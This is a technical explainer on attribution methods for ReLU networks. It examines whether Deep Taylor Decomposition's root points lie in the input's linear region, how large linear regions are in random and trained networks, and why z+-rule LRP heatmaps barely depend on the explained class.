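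Sixt and Landgraf's pseudocode appears to avoid the problem when calculating relevances by differentiating the weighted sum that enters the ReLU. It does not include the comparison of gradients, so it doesn't show how they handled boundaries in that step. If they tested the points in the pseudocode, the problem mainly affects the output unit, because that unit's relevance equals its activation. If they instead tested the roots given by the formula, the problem affects every active unit, and the true share of valid points could be considerably higher than the published one.

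The remedy is to take the gradient a tiny step away from the root, toward the input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which analyzes another attribution method, makes the related assumption that the input lies in the interior of its activation region, so that any sufficiently small change leaves every unit's on/off state unchanged.

### What a match proves

Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points with equal gradients are only certain to share a region if a path with that same gradient connects them. Sixt and Landgraf didn't test for the path because it is harder to check. Apart from the boundary problem, the percentage of points with matching gradients is therefore an upper bound on the percentage in the right region.

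In this network, the bound is probably exact. Ten random weight vectors in ten dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so there is only one way to write the network's gradient as a combination of the first layer's weight vectors. The vectors with non-zero coefficients belong to the units that are on. The sizes of the coefficients then determine which second-layer units are on, because each choice of units gives a different sum of random weights. Two points with the same non-zero gradient therefore have the same activation pattern, at least among the units that affect the output. Activation regions are convex, so the two points also share a linear region.

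This argument does not apply to all trained networks. If the first layer has more units than the network has inputs, its weight vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Some trained networks also have many weights that are exactly zero, so a unit can switch on or off without affecting the output.

### A stronger test

For a general network, one can decide most cases with a few cheap comparisons and examine the path only where they fail:

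1. **Move off the boundary.** If the expansion point x̃ lies on a boundary, replace it with a point a tiny step closer to x. The step must be short enough not to cross another boundary.
2. **Compare the activation patterns.** If every unit is in the same state at both points, they share a linear region. *SpecXAI* (2023), which treats a network as a collection of linear models, also uses matching activation signs in this way. One can ignore any unit that has no connection to the explained output, such as the other nine output units in Sixt and Landgraf's network.
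3. **Compare the gradients.** If the patterns differ and the gradients do too, the points lie in different linear regions. Rounding errors call for a small tolerance here.
4. **Compare the constants.** If both gradients equal g, check whether f(x) − f(x̃) equals g·(x − x̃). If it does not, the points lie in different regions, because the equation holds along any path on which the gradient stays at g.
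5. **Walk the segment.** If the constants agree as well, calculate where the straight line from x̃ to x crosses a boundary and compute the gradient on each piece. If it is g on all of them, the points share a region.

Comparing the constants takes almost no computation and detects mismatches that comparing gradients misses. For example, it distinguishes (0, 0.5) from (0, 2.5) in the three-unit network from the first section, where the gradients are equal but the outputs are 1 and 0.

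If the constants agree, the expansion around x̃ gives the correct output at x, whatever lies between them. The walk is then only needed to decide whether the points belong to one connected region. Sampling the segment isn't enough to decide this, because it can miss a thin region between two samples. The method in *SpecXAI* has the same limitation, since it looks for regions by perturbing the input and checking whether the network's linear formula changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method calculates the crossings, so it doesn't miss thin regions.

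If a walk meets another gradient, its endpoints may still lie in the same linear region, because a linear region can bend around an area with a different gradient. The region that contains (0, 2.5) and (0, −1.5) in the three-unit network does this. Deciding such a case in general would require searching the neighbouring activation regions for a path around that area.

The answer also depends on how a linear region is defined. ORCHID's *A rigorous study of the DTD*, an online summary of Sixt and Landgraf's paper, requires the gradient to be the same at every point on the straight line between the two inputs. Sixt and Landgraf allow any path between them. Under ORCHID's definition, the straight-line walk is enough to decide every case, and (0, 2.5) and (0, −1.5) count as a mismatch even though an expansion from one to the other is exact.

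### Measuring the error as well

Even a perfect test of region membership would not measure the error in the explanation. It would count one mismatch whether a point lies just across a boundary where the gradient hardly changes or several boundaries away where the output has a completely different slope. Reporting the residual of each expansion as a fraction of the output would be more informative.

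The experiment also computes gradients of the network function, whereas DTD expands the relevances of single units, which can have different linear regions. Sixt and Landgraf write that their result violates Proposition 1, but the proposition requires true roots, and most of the points in the pseudocode are not roots of their units.

One could test DTD's own assumption by recalculating the factor in the relevance model at several points between the root and the input. In the example with x = (3, 1), DTD holds the factor of h₁ at 0.25 from the input to the root at (1, 1). The factor's true value is 0.25 at the input, 0.5 at (2, 1), and 1 from (1.5, 1) to the root, so DTD understates it by up to three quarters.

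### One network, without training

Sixt and Landgraf point out that one network is enough to disprove the general claim that DTD's rules always choose a point in the network's linear region. The experiment gives good reason to reject that claim, although a precise refutation for the root-finding rules would need to handle the boundary cases explicitly. The worked example with (1, 1) and (3, 1) refutes the claim unambiguously for the z⁺-rule, because the gradient differs even on the root's active side.

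The experiment does not estimate how common the mismatch is in networks that people use. With 1,000 inputs, the sampling error in the 38.70% figure is at most about three percentage points, but only for this one set of weights. Different random weights, or a wider or deeper network, might give a very different result. Training also changes the weights, which changes the boundaries, the relevances and the distance to each root.

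No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on trained networks. ORCHID summarises the argument without new measurements. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* attributes DTD's disappointing performance to roots outside the linear region. Sixt and Landgraf's test cannot establish that link because it compared gradients and outputs, not the quality of explanations.

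Sixt and Landgraf expect the mismatch to be worse in more complex networks, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. That is plausible, but the number of boundaries between an input and its expansion point depends on how far apart the two points are and how densely the boundaries are packed between them, which the total number of regions does not determine.

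## How large linear regions are in random and trained networks

Sixt and Landgraf based their prediction for more complex networks on the number of linear regions, but a network can have a huge number of regions and still have few boundaries along any one line.

In the first layer of their network, for example, ten units with random weights divide a ten-dimensional input space into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, since every combination of on and off units occurs somewhere. But a straight line can cross each unit's hyperplane only once, so it crosses at most ten boundaries.

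The distance from an input to the nearest boundary can be misleading in the same way. For the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂), the input (10, 9.99) is only 0.007 from the boundary. The origin is 14 away and lies on the boundary, but the rest of the segment between them is on the active side, so an expansion at the origin is exact if it uses the active-side gradient.

### Exponential and linear counts

Exponential growth is possible because a layer can fold its input. The function

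T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If T(x) becomes the input of an identical layer, the second layer goes through its whole range twice, so T(T(x)) has two peaks and four linear pieces. Ten such layers, with only 20 units in total, produce 1,024 pieces on a line of length 1. Montúfar and colleagues studied the exponential worst case in 2014, and this is the result that Sixt and Landgraf cite.

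Such networks need very particular weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, which severely reduced the number of pieces. At the other extreme, a network whose weights are all zero has a single region, whatever its size.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units and the length of the segment. This is because each unit's weighted sum usually rises and falls only moderately along a line, so it passes through zero a limited number of times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whichever layer it is in. But their upper bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers.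 That sum is 0.013 for four layers of 300 units but 10 for a hundred layers of ten units, so the bound is weak for very deep, narrow networks.

They also counted the exact number of regions along lines through the origin and a random training image, in networks with three hidden layers that classify MNIST digits. They used 100 lines in each of six training runs. Before training, the number of regions on a line was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

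In a network with three layers of 64 units, a line therefore crosses roughly 192 regions. For a square in the plane through three training images, Hanin and Rolnick expected about 192², or 37,000, and found a number of that order. They suggest that the exponent keeps growing with the number of input dimensions. The total number of regions is thus so large mainly because the input space has 784 dimensions, and a single line crosses almost none of them.

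### Where the crossings lie

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved a sharper result for random networks with one input and one output. As the layers become infinitely wide, the expected number of boundaries divided by the number of hidden units approaches 1. Their proof also gives the positions. The expected number of times that a unit in layer ℓ switches between −B and B is

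(2/π)·arctan(√2·B/(σ√ℓ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the biases. Half of the crossings therefore lie within σ√(ℓ/2) of the origin.

In Hanin and Rolnick's experiment, the biases started with a standard deviation of only 0.001. With 784 inputs instead of one, the first layer's weights are smaller by a factor of 28, so all distances along the line are 28 times larger. Half of the first layer's crossings lie within 0.02 of the origin. A typical MNIST image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, is about 9.4 from the origin. If we apply the formula to three layers of 64 units, only one or two of the roughly 192 crossings should lie between the image and a point at distance 1 from the origin.

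The line from the image to the origin crosses about as many boundaries as the network has units, but the gradient at the image remains correct for most of the way, so gradient×input has only a small error. An expansion that uses the gradient at the origin would be badly wrong, because gradient jumps close to the expansion point contribute almost in full to the residual. This estimate describes random networks with tiny biases. It may not hold after training, which can move the crossings without changing their number.

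The formula also implies that, far from the origin, the expected number of crossings per unit in layer ℓ grows as √ℓ, so the total over L layers of equal width grows as L^(3/2). Doubling the depth produces about 2.8 times as many distant crossings. Sixt and Landgraf's prediction is therefore right about the direction for wide random networks, provided that the expansion points don't move closer to the input as the network gets deeper. But the growth is far slower than one would expect from the exponential count.

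### The distance to the nearest boundary

For a given input x, suppose a unit has the weighted sum z with gradient ∇z. Inside x's activation region, z is a linear function of the input, so it reaches zero at a distance of

|z| / ‖∇z‖.

The smallest of these values over all hidden units is the margin of x: the radius of the largest ball around x in which no unit switches. Take the earlier network

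h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 1.5)

y = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

at (2, 1). The distances for the three units are 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. The z⁺ root of h₁ at (1, 1) is 1 away, and h₂ switches off halfway there. In other directions, the region has no limit. One can raise x₁ or lower x₂ as far as one likes without switching any unit.

The margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary, usually shrinks as a network gets more units. If N boundaries lie at independent random distances between 0 and a, the nearest is on average a/(N + 1) away. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in random networks, the average margin is at least some constant divided by the number of units. This is only a lower bound, so it does not show that margins are actually small. To test that, they measured the margin at 10,000 random points and averaged the results over 12 training runs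 on MNIST. The average margin multiplied by the number of units stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training, and real training and test images gave similar results. Individual margins varied over many orders of magnitude.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured margins in a trained MNIST network with four hidden layers of 300 units. The median margin over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Hanin and Rolnick's range predicts a mean between 0.0003 and 0.0013 for 1,200 units. The two results agree well, although the networks differ and the comparison is between a median and a mean.

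Lee and colleagues also measured the smallest single-pixel change that switches a unit. For the median image, it was 0.0053. Digital images usually store 256 grey levels, which are 0.0039 apart, so changing the most sensitive pixel by two levels is enough to leave the activation region.

The black image is a common expansion point. Lee and colleagues give the mean pixel value of MNIST as 0.1307 and the standard deviation as 0.3081, so the mean squared pixel value is 0.1307² + 0.3081² ≈ 0.112. The distance from a typical image to the black image is therefore √(784·0.112) ≈ 9.4, which is about 16,000 times the median margin and about 1,000 times the largest margin among the test images.

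The ratio overstates the problem because the margin is the distance in the direction where a boundary is closest. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary. A step in that direction typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about 1/28 of the step's length, so the boundary is typically at least 28 times as far away as it is in the closest direction. Half of all directions lead away from it. But 28 times the median margin is still only 0.017, and the black image is more than 500 times as far away as that.

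Another result from the same experiment does not depend on a direction. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a linear region. Lee and colleagues established this by comparing the gradients of all ten class scores together, and every image had a different set. If one explains a digit by expanding the network around another real digit, the expansion point is therefore almost certain to be in the wrong region. (Two images could still have the same gradient for one class score and differ only in the others, but with this many units, that is unlikely.)

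### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues wanted networks whose gradients stay the same over a larger area, partly to make gradient-based explanations more reliable. One could train directly for a larger margin, but the margin depends only on the nearest unit, and the division by ‖∇z‖ makes the optimisation unstable. They instead add a penalty for every unit:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|).

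The first term makes the weighted sum change more slowly, and the second pushes it away from zero. Both move the unit's boundary away from the training images.

| Training | Test accuracy | Median margin | Largest margin | Distance to black image ÷ median margin | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | about 16,000 | 10,000 |
| penalty with C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | about 1,000 | 9,986 |
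| penalty with C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | about 300 | 8,523 |

The median margin grew about fifteenfold with no loss of accuracy, and about fiftyfold with a loss of one percentage point. In the last network, some regions contained images of different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7. But the distance to the black image was still more than 20 times the largest margin. This kind of training makes an explanation more stable under small changes to the image, but it does not bring a distant baseline within the guaranteed distance.

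The penalty is also slow to compute because it needs the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues calculate these gradients by fixing all units in their current on or off state, which makes the network linear, and then feeding in an all-zero image and one image per pixel with only that pixel set to 1. A unit's slope for a pixel is the difference between its sum for that pixel's image and its sum for the all-zero image. This method reduced the time per training step from 312 to 27 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for ordinary training. Estimating the penalty from three random pixels at each step took 3 milliseconds and gave comparable accuracy and margins.

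Calculating the margins required too much computation for a larger network, an 18-layer ResNet that classifies colour photographs with about 270,000 input values each. Lee and colleagues instead searched for the largest change in the gradient when each pixel could move by up to 8/256. Their penalty reduced the median of this change by only about 6%. In the ordinarily trained network, these alterations changed the predicted class of only 42 of the 1,024 photographs. The gradient can therefore change close to an image while the prediction stays the same.

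### Long, narrow regions

A small margin shows that a region is thin in at least one direction. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far regions extend in other directions. They trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, some with batch normalisation and some with dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each of 1,000 test images and each of the ten digits, they searched the image's activation region for the point that the network most confidently assigns to that digit. This search is manageable because the region is convex and the class scores are linear within it.

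The table gives the average distance from the image to the farthest of these ten points. Zhang and Wu scaled the pixels from −1 to 1. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1, so its distances are half of theirs. The last column gives the average number of digit classes that the network predicts within the region.

| Network | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Farthest point | Classes in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
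| plain | 0.001 | 97.8% | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| plain | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 12.7 | 1.0 |

In the plain networks, the regions extend farther than 9.4, the distance between a typical image and the black image. But with 3,072 units, Hanin and Rolnick's range would put the average margin below 0.0005. If that range applies here, the regions are tens of thousands of times as long as the margin, so a small margin alone doesn't imply a mismatch. Whether there is one depends on the direction of the expansion point.

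The last column has a consequence for root points. Suppose the network classifies an image as a 9, and the image's region also contains a point that the network classifies as a 4. The region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between them, and the two class scores must be equal somewhere on that segment. That point is a root of the difference between the two scores, and an expansion of the difference around it is exact. In the plain network with the lower learning rate, such a root exists for most of the other nine classes. Sixt and Landgraf's remark that tiny regions confine valid expansion points to a small neighbourhood therefore does not hold for every trained network.

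This only helps explain why the network scores one class higher than another. It does not guarantee a root for the score of a single class, and a point found by optimisation need not resemble a digit. The result is also fragile, because the plain network with the higher learning rate has almost the same accuracy but its regions rarely contain a second class.

Zhang and Wu also examined how much the gradient changes between neighbouring regions. They followed 100 random directions from each of 1,000 test images, for a distance of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. They chose directions in which the image's own linear formula predicts no change in the class scores. In each new region, they calculated the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores and compared its direction with that of the gradient at the image. The two directions were usually very similar, though slightly less so with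 batch normalisation.

A mismatch with a nearby region may therefore cause only a small error, in which case counting mismatches overstates the error. But a distance of 0.1 is about 1% of the way to the black image, and small changes can add up over a longer distance. Zhang and Wu also cite earlier findings that the similarity falls rapidly in deeper networks.

### From pixels to hidden layers

All these distances are between images or other points in input space. For DTD, they apply directly only to the last step of the backward pass, which expands the units of the first hidden layer in terms of the pixels. In every earlier step, the root is a list of a hidden layer's activations.

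Absolute distances between a layer's activations mean little. If you double the layer's weights and biases and halve the weights that lead out of it, these distances all double, but the network computes the same function. A useful measurement would have to compare the distance to the root with the distance to the first boundary on the way.

Changes to a later layer's activations also have fewer region boundaries to cross. In the network that Lee and colleagues trained, a change to the image can switch any of 1,200 units, but a change to the third hidden layer's activations can switch only the 300 units of the fourth. Region mismatch could therefore be less common near the output than near the pixels.

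The margin formula is closely related to the w²-rule. The nearest root of a unit is |z|/‖w‖ away from the activations of the layer below, which is also the distance to that unit's boundary. Whether another unit switches before the root is reached depends on the angle between the two units' weight vectors. For example, suppose two units have weight vectors of length 1 and sums of 1 and 0.5. Moving to the root of the first unit lowers the second unit's sum by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, the second unit's sum does not change, even though its boundary is closer. If the cosine is 0.8, the second unit's sum falls to −0.3, so it switches off before the first unit reaches its root.

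Zhang and Wu measured related angles, those between different units' gradients with respect to the pixels. They found that the units' boundaries become more nearly parallel in deeper layers, and that batch normalisation makes them more nearly perpendicular. For a hidden-layer root, however, the angles that matter are those between the units' weight vectors, together with the effects on any later layers. Two units in a deep layer can have similar pixel gradients even if their weight vectors are perpendicular, because they receive signals through the same earlier layers.

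## Tests of the finished heatmaps on image models

A heatmap should depend on the output it explains. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog", and both should change when someone replaces the part of the network that distinguishes the two. Researchers can check this without knowing the expansion points. DTD's z⁺-rule fails the check on standard image networks, but the failure has little to do with linear regions.

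### Randomising the later layers

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for heatmaps. They replaced some of a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether the maps changed. Randomising the weights makes the outputs meaningless, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining them. They reported that one method, guided backpropagation, failed the check. This method discards negative values from the gradient as it passes back through the network.

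Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied the check to many more methods in *When Explanations Lie*. They tested DTD, several versions of LRP, and other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule: Excitation Backprop, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, Deconvnet, RectGrad, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. They used a six-layer network for CIFAR-10 and two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which classify ImageNet photographs. All results come from 200 validation images.

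They randomised the last layer of VGG-16, then the last two, and so on. They compared the new maps with the originals using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, so they also compared each pair of maps with one of the two inverted and kept the higher value.

For one group of methods, similarity stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. This group included DTD and LRP-α₁β₀ (another name for the z⁺-rule). The heatmaps changed for the other group, which included LRP-0 (here equivalent to gradient×input) and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image.

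A second test kept the weights unchanged and compared each method's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class. The same methods failed, with similarities very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one image, the LRP-α₁β₀ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical.

Sixt and colleagues also replaced the relevances of a late layer with random numbers and passed them back to the input. They repeated this on the same image with different random numbers and measured the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Nearly every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median for LRP-α₁β₀ was within a millionth of 1.

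In the convolutional layers, they calculated this cosine separately for each position in the image. A value near 1 therefore shows that the pattern at each position is fixed, but the amount of relevance could still shift from one position to another.

### Why the maps lose the class

The z⁺-rule divides each unit's relevance only among its exciting inputs, so the shares are never negative, and they add up to 1. A layer's shares form a matrix with one column for each unit that passes relevance down. The backward pass multiplies the output's relevance by each layer's matrix in turn.

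Suppose a network has two classes and three layers with two units each. The explanation of class 1 starts with all the relevance on the first output unit, and the explanation of class 2 starts with all of it on the second.

| Layer | Columns of its matrix | Explaining class 1 | Explaining class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | – | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| third | (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) |
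| second | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| first | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.58, 0.42) |

The two explanations start with nothing in common and end almost equal because each layer replaces both with weighted averages of its two columns. With two units per layer, each layer multiplies the gap between the explanations by the gap between its columns. The column gaps here are −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the final gap is their product, −0.03. With ten layers and a column gap of 0.3 in each, the final gap would be about 0.000006.

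In the limit, all the columns of the product are equal, so the matrix has rank one and multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of the same column. The map is therefore a fixed pattern times the total relevance. Choosing another class changes only the size of that total, or its sign if the class has a negative score, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in size.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if they have no non-zero entry in the same place, which for the z⁺-rule means that two units share no exciting input. Fully connected layers meet the condition. A 1×1 convolution does not, because units at different positions have separate inputs, so the relevances converge only within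 each position. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring positions, so the relevances converge across the whole image, but more slowly.

The theorem applies to an infinite chain of matrices and doesn't give a rate of convergence, so the same authors simulated chains with the layer sizes of VGG-16. With random non-negative matrices, the columns of the product converged exponentially fast and were equal to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

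Negative entries can keep a matrix's columns pointing in different directions, but they don't guarantee it. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) has perpendicular columns, and so does every power of it. The matrices in LRP-α₂β₁ also have some negative entries, but its maps still converged. LRP-α₅β₄, which gives inhibition more weight, converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

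DeepLIFT gives more direct evidence that the signs matter. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each contribute to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed these cross-contributions, DeepLIFT converged too.

Besides averaging, the z⁺-rule loses information by ignoring inhibition. Suppose the scores for two classes are

cat = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃)

dog = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2h₄).

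The classes differ only in which unit inhibits them. The z⁺-rule divides both scores between h₁ and h₂ in the same ratio, so the maps are already the same after one layer, apart from their magnitude.

### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

Most photographs in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain only one labelled object, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the class can still highlight the right thing. A better test needs images with several objects, where we know which one matters. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) builds such a test from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them.

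Their benchmark has 10,000 images, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the network chooses among 28 answers. The software that generates the scene determines which pixels belong to the sphere, so it can mark them in a mask. For 39,761 simple questions, the mask contains a single object. Another 100,000 questions are complex and involve comparing or counting objects. The benchmark provides several masks for each of these, because the relevant objects can be defined in more than one way.

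Arras and colleagues propose two scores. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and gives the fraction of them that lie inside it. If the object covers 500 pixels and 400 of the 500 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8. Neither score requires altering images or retraining the network, as other tests do, and a retrained network may behave differently from the one being explained.

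The benchmark compared ten explanation methods and reported the best-scoring variant of each, including the best of ten ways to combine the three colour channels into one number. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, since users normally have no masks for choosing a variant.

In the version of the study published in 2022, LRP-α₁β₀ did particularly well at highlighting the object in question. The paper suggested that the convergence found in 2020 might matter only in very deep networks. That is hard to reconcile with the almost complete convergence in the six-layer network.

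Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with their own copy of the network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original. They compared 1,000 LRP-α₁β₀ maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as another shape) and with maps for a different question about the same image. The maps did not visibly change with the wrong answer, but a different question clearly moved the relevance to other objects and changed about ten times as many pixels by nearly the full range of the map.

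Both findings can be correct because the question and the answer enter the calculation at different places. The question is an input to the network, so changing it changes the activations and therefore the z⁺-rule's matrices. The choice of answer affects only the vector that these matrices multiply.

In the small example, suppose another question changes the columns of the second layer's matrix to (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). The maps for the two classes become (0.45, 0.55) and (0.44, 0.56), so the second input now has more relevance than the first for both classes.

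The network's design also helps. Its convolutional layers reduce the image to an 8×8 grid. The network then forms all 4,096 pairs of grid positions, attaches an encoding of the question to each pair, and processes the pairs in fully connected layers. According to Sixt and Landgraf, positions that match the question receive more relevance because the network learns to encode images and questions in compatible ways. The convolutional layers mix distant positions very little, so this relevance stays near the right object as it is propagated back to the pixels.

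The benchmark could not have detected the problem, because Arras and colleagues always explained the answer that the network gave. A heatmap that depends on the question but not on the answer being explained can get a perfect score.

Similar maps for "metal" and "rubber" are less worrying than similar maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals, because the evidence for both materials is on the cyan sphere and both maps should highlight it. But a bright reflection is presumably evidence for metal and against rubber, and an explanation of the answer should show this as well as where the evidence is. The z⁺-rule cannot, since it assigns no negative relevance when the score is positive.

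Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the maps are independent of the network's deeper layers. Their experiment supports this directly only for the last layer, because choosing another output to explain has the same effect as swapping two outputs' weights in that layer. For the layers below it, the conclusion depends on the theorem and the randomisation study. Even the narrower result means that if someone altered the last layer so that the network's output was "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not reveal the change.

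Arras and colleagues argue more generally that it is not surprising if maps for different classes look alike, because a classifier detects all the important features of an image before its last layer combines them into class scores. This explains why the maps might highlight the same objects, but not why the z⁺-rule's maps were almost identical when other methods produced clearly different ones on the same networks.

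### Composite rules

LRP's developers knew about the weakness. Montavon and colleagues had recommended using few fully connected layers so that the relevance stays connected to the predicted concept. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) instead assigns different rules to different layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods for applications of convolutional neural networks in geoscience* (2022) describes this composite as applying LRP-0 to the fully connected layers and an LRP-αβ rule, such as the z⁺-rule, to the convolutional layers. A common variant adds a "flat" rule in the lowest layers.

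LRP-0 allows negative relevance, so the relevance that reaches the convolutional layers still depends on the class. The z⁺-rule then gives each area of the image a nearly fixed pattern. Let p₁ be the pattern for the left half of a photograph, which shows a cat, and p₂ the pattern for the right half, which shows a dog. The map for "cat" might be 3p₁ − 2p₂ and the map for "dog" −2p₁ + 3p₂. The two maps clearly differ, and each highlights the correct animal.

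The patterns do not change, however. When the network chooses "spaniel" over "terrier", the evidence for both is on the same dog, so the composite can brighten or darken the whole dog but can hardly bring out different details. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to scaling a fixed map on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8×8 positions, the class controls 64 brightness levels, one per position.

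Sixt and colleagues tested composites with the α₁β₀ and α₂β₁ rules. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed, but mainly in the brightness of whole areas. In ResNet-50, the composites did not prevent the whole image from converging. That network has only one fully connected layer, so almost the entire backward pass uses the z⁺-rule. Its last convolutional layers also work on a grid of 7×7 positions, so a few ordinary filters are enough to mix all of them.

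Another remedy, contrastive LRP, computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, rescales both to the same total, and subtracts the second from the first. In the small example, subtracting the map for class 2 from the map for class 1 gives (−0.03, 0.03). The subtraction isolates whatever information about the class has survived, but it can't recover what the earlier steps have lost. With enough layers, the difference would be only rounding error.

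Composites improve heatmaps in practice when the classes occupy different parts of an image. They are less useful for DTD's theory, because the improvement comes from replacing the z⁺-rule with LRP-0, which does not involve finding a root.

### Objections to randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn against using randomisation as the main criterion for choosing or rejecting a method. Several of them helped develop LRP.

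They show that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. A method that produces new random noise each time passes perfectly, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a method, and it makes little sense to rank methods by how much their maps change.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when the network is randomised from the top down. The activations below the randomised layers stay the same, and strongly active channels are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above them are random. Suppose one unit is ten times as active as another, and their weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The more active unit then makes the larger contribution, in absolute value, with probability (2/π)·arctan(10), or about 94%.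 An accurate map of the randomised network should therefore partly resemble the original map.

This is a good reason not to require a similarity of zero, but it does not explain similarities near 1, because LRP-0 and DeepLIFT produced much lower values in the same randomised networks. It also does not affect the tests that used a different class or random starting relevances, since neither changed any weights. The case against the z⁺-rule would be nearly as strong without the weight-randomisation test.

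*When Explanations Lie* itself gives reasons why the insensitivity may be harmless in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, the whole brain is affected and there is little conflicting evidence, so a map of the relevant low-level features may be enough.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information that the network used in its decision, and should not be read as scores for the inputs. This reading fits the CLEVR-XAI results, where the maps show the object that the question is about but hardly depend on the answer. It also gives up DTD's aim of dividing a particular output among the pixels. Insensitivity to weights is still a recognised problem for this family of methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failed sanity checks as the typical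 failure of backpropagation with modified rules, and gives guided backpropagation as an example.

### Region mismatch or non-negative shares?

Sixt and Landgraf write that the flaws in DTD explain why its heatmaps are independent of the output. This is true in the sense that DTD places so few restrictions on roots that it permits the choice that produces the non-negative matrices. They also found that roots lie in the wrong linear region, but there are three reasons to doubt that this causes the insensitivity.

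The z⁺-rule's shares don't depend on how far the expansion point is from the input. Suppose the expansion point lies only a fraction s of the way from the input to a unit's root. Each relevance shrinks by the same factor s, so the shares are unchanged after rescaling. One can therefore make s small enough to keep every expansion point inside the input's linear region without changing the finished heatmap, so a heatmap that did not depend on the class before still won't.

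The maps for different classes can converge even when every expansion is exact. This happens in a deep network with no biases whose weights are all positive and of similar size. For positive inputs, every unit is on, so the network is linear. The expansions are exact because each unit's z⁺ root is the origin, which lies on the edge of that linear region, and the factors in the relevance model are constant. The maps converge because the weight matrices are positive. Their similarity is correct here, since the class scores depend on the pixels in almost the same proportions. The z⁺-rule goes wrong in ordinary networks because it ignores their negative weights.

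LRP-0 can have a mismatch without converging. With negative biases, its expansion point is in the wrong region whenever the output is positive, but its maps can still depend strongly on the class. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because LRP-0 takes its slopes at the input and uses the origin only to measure distances.

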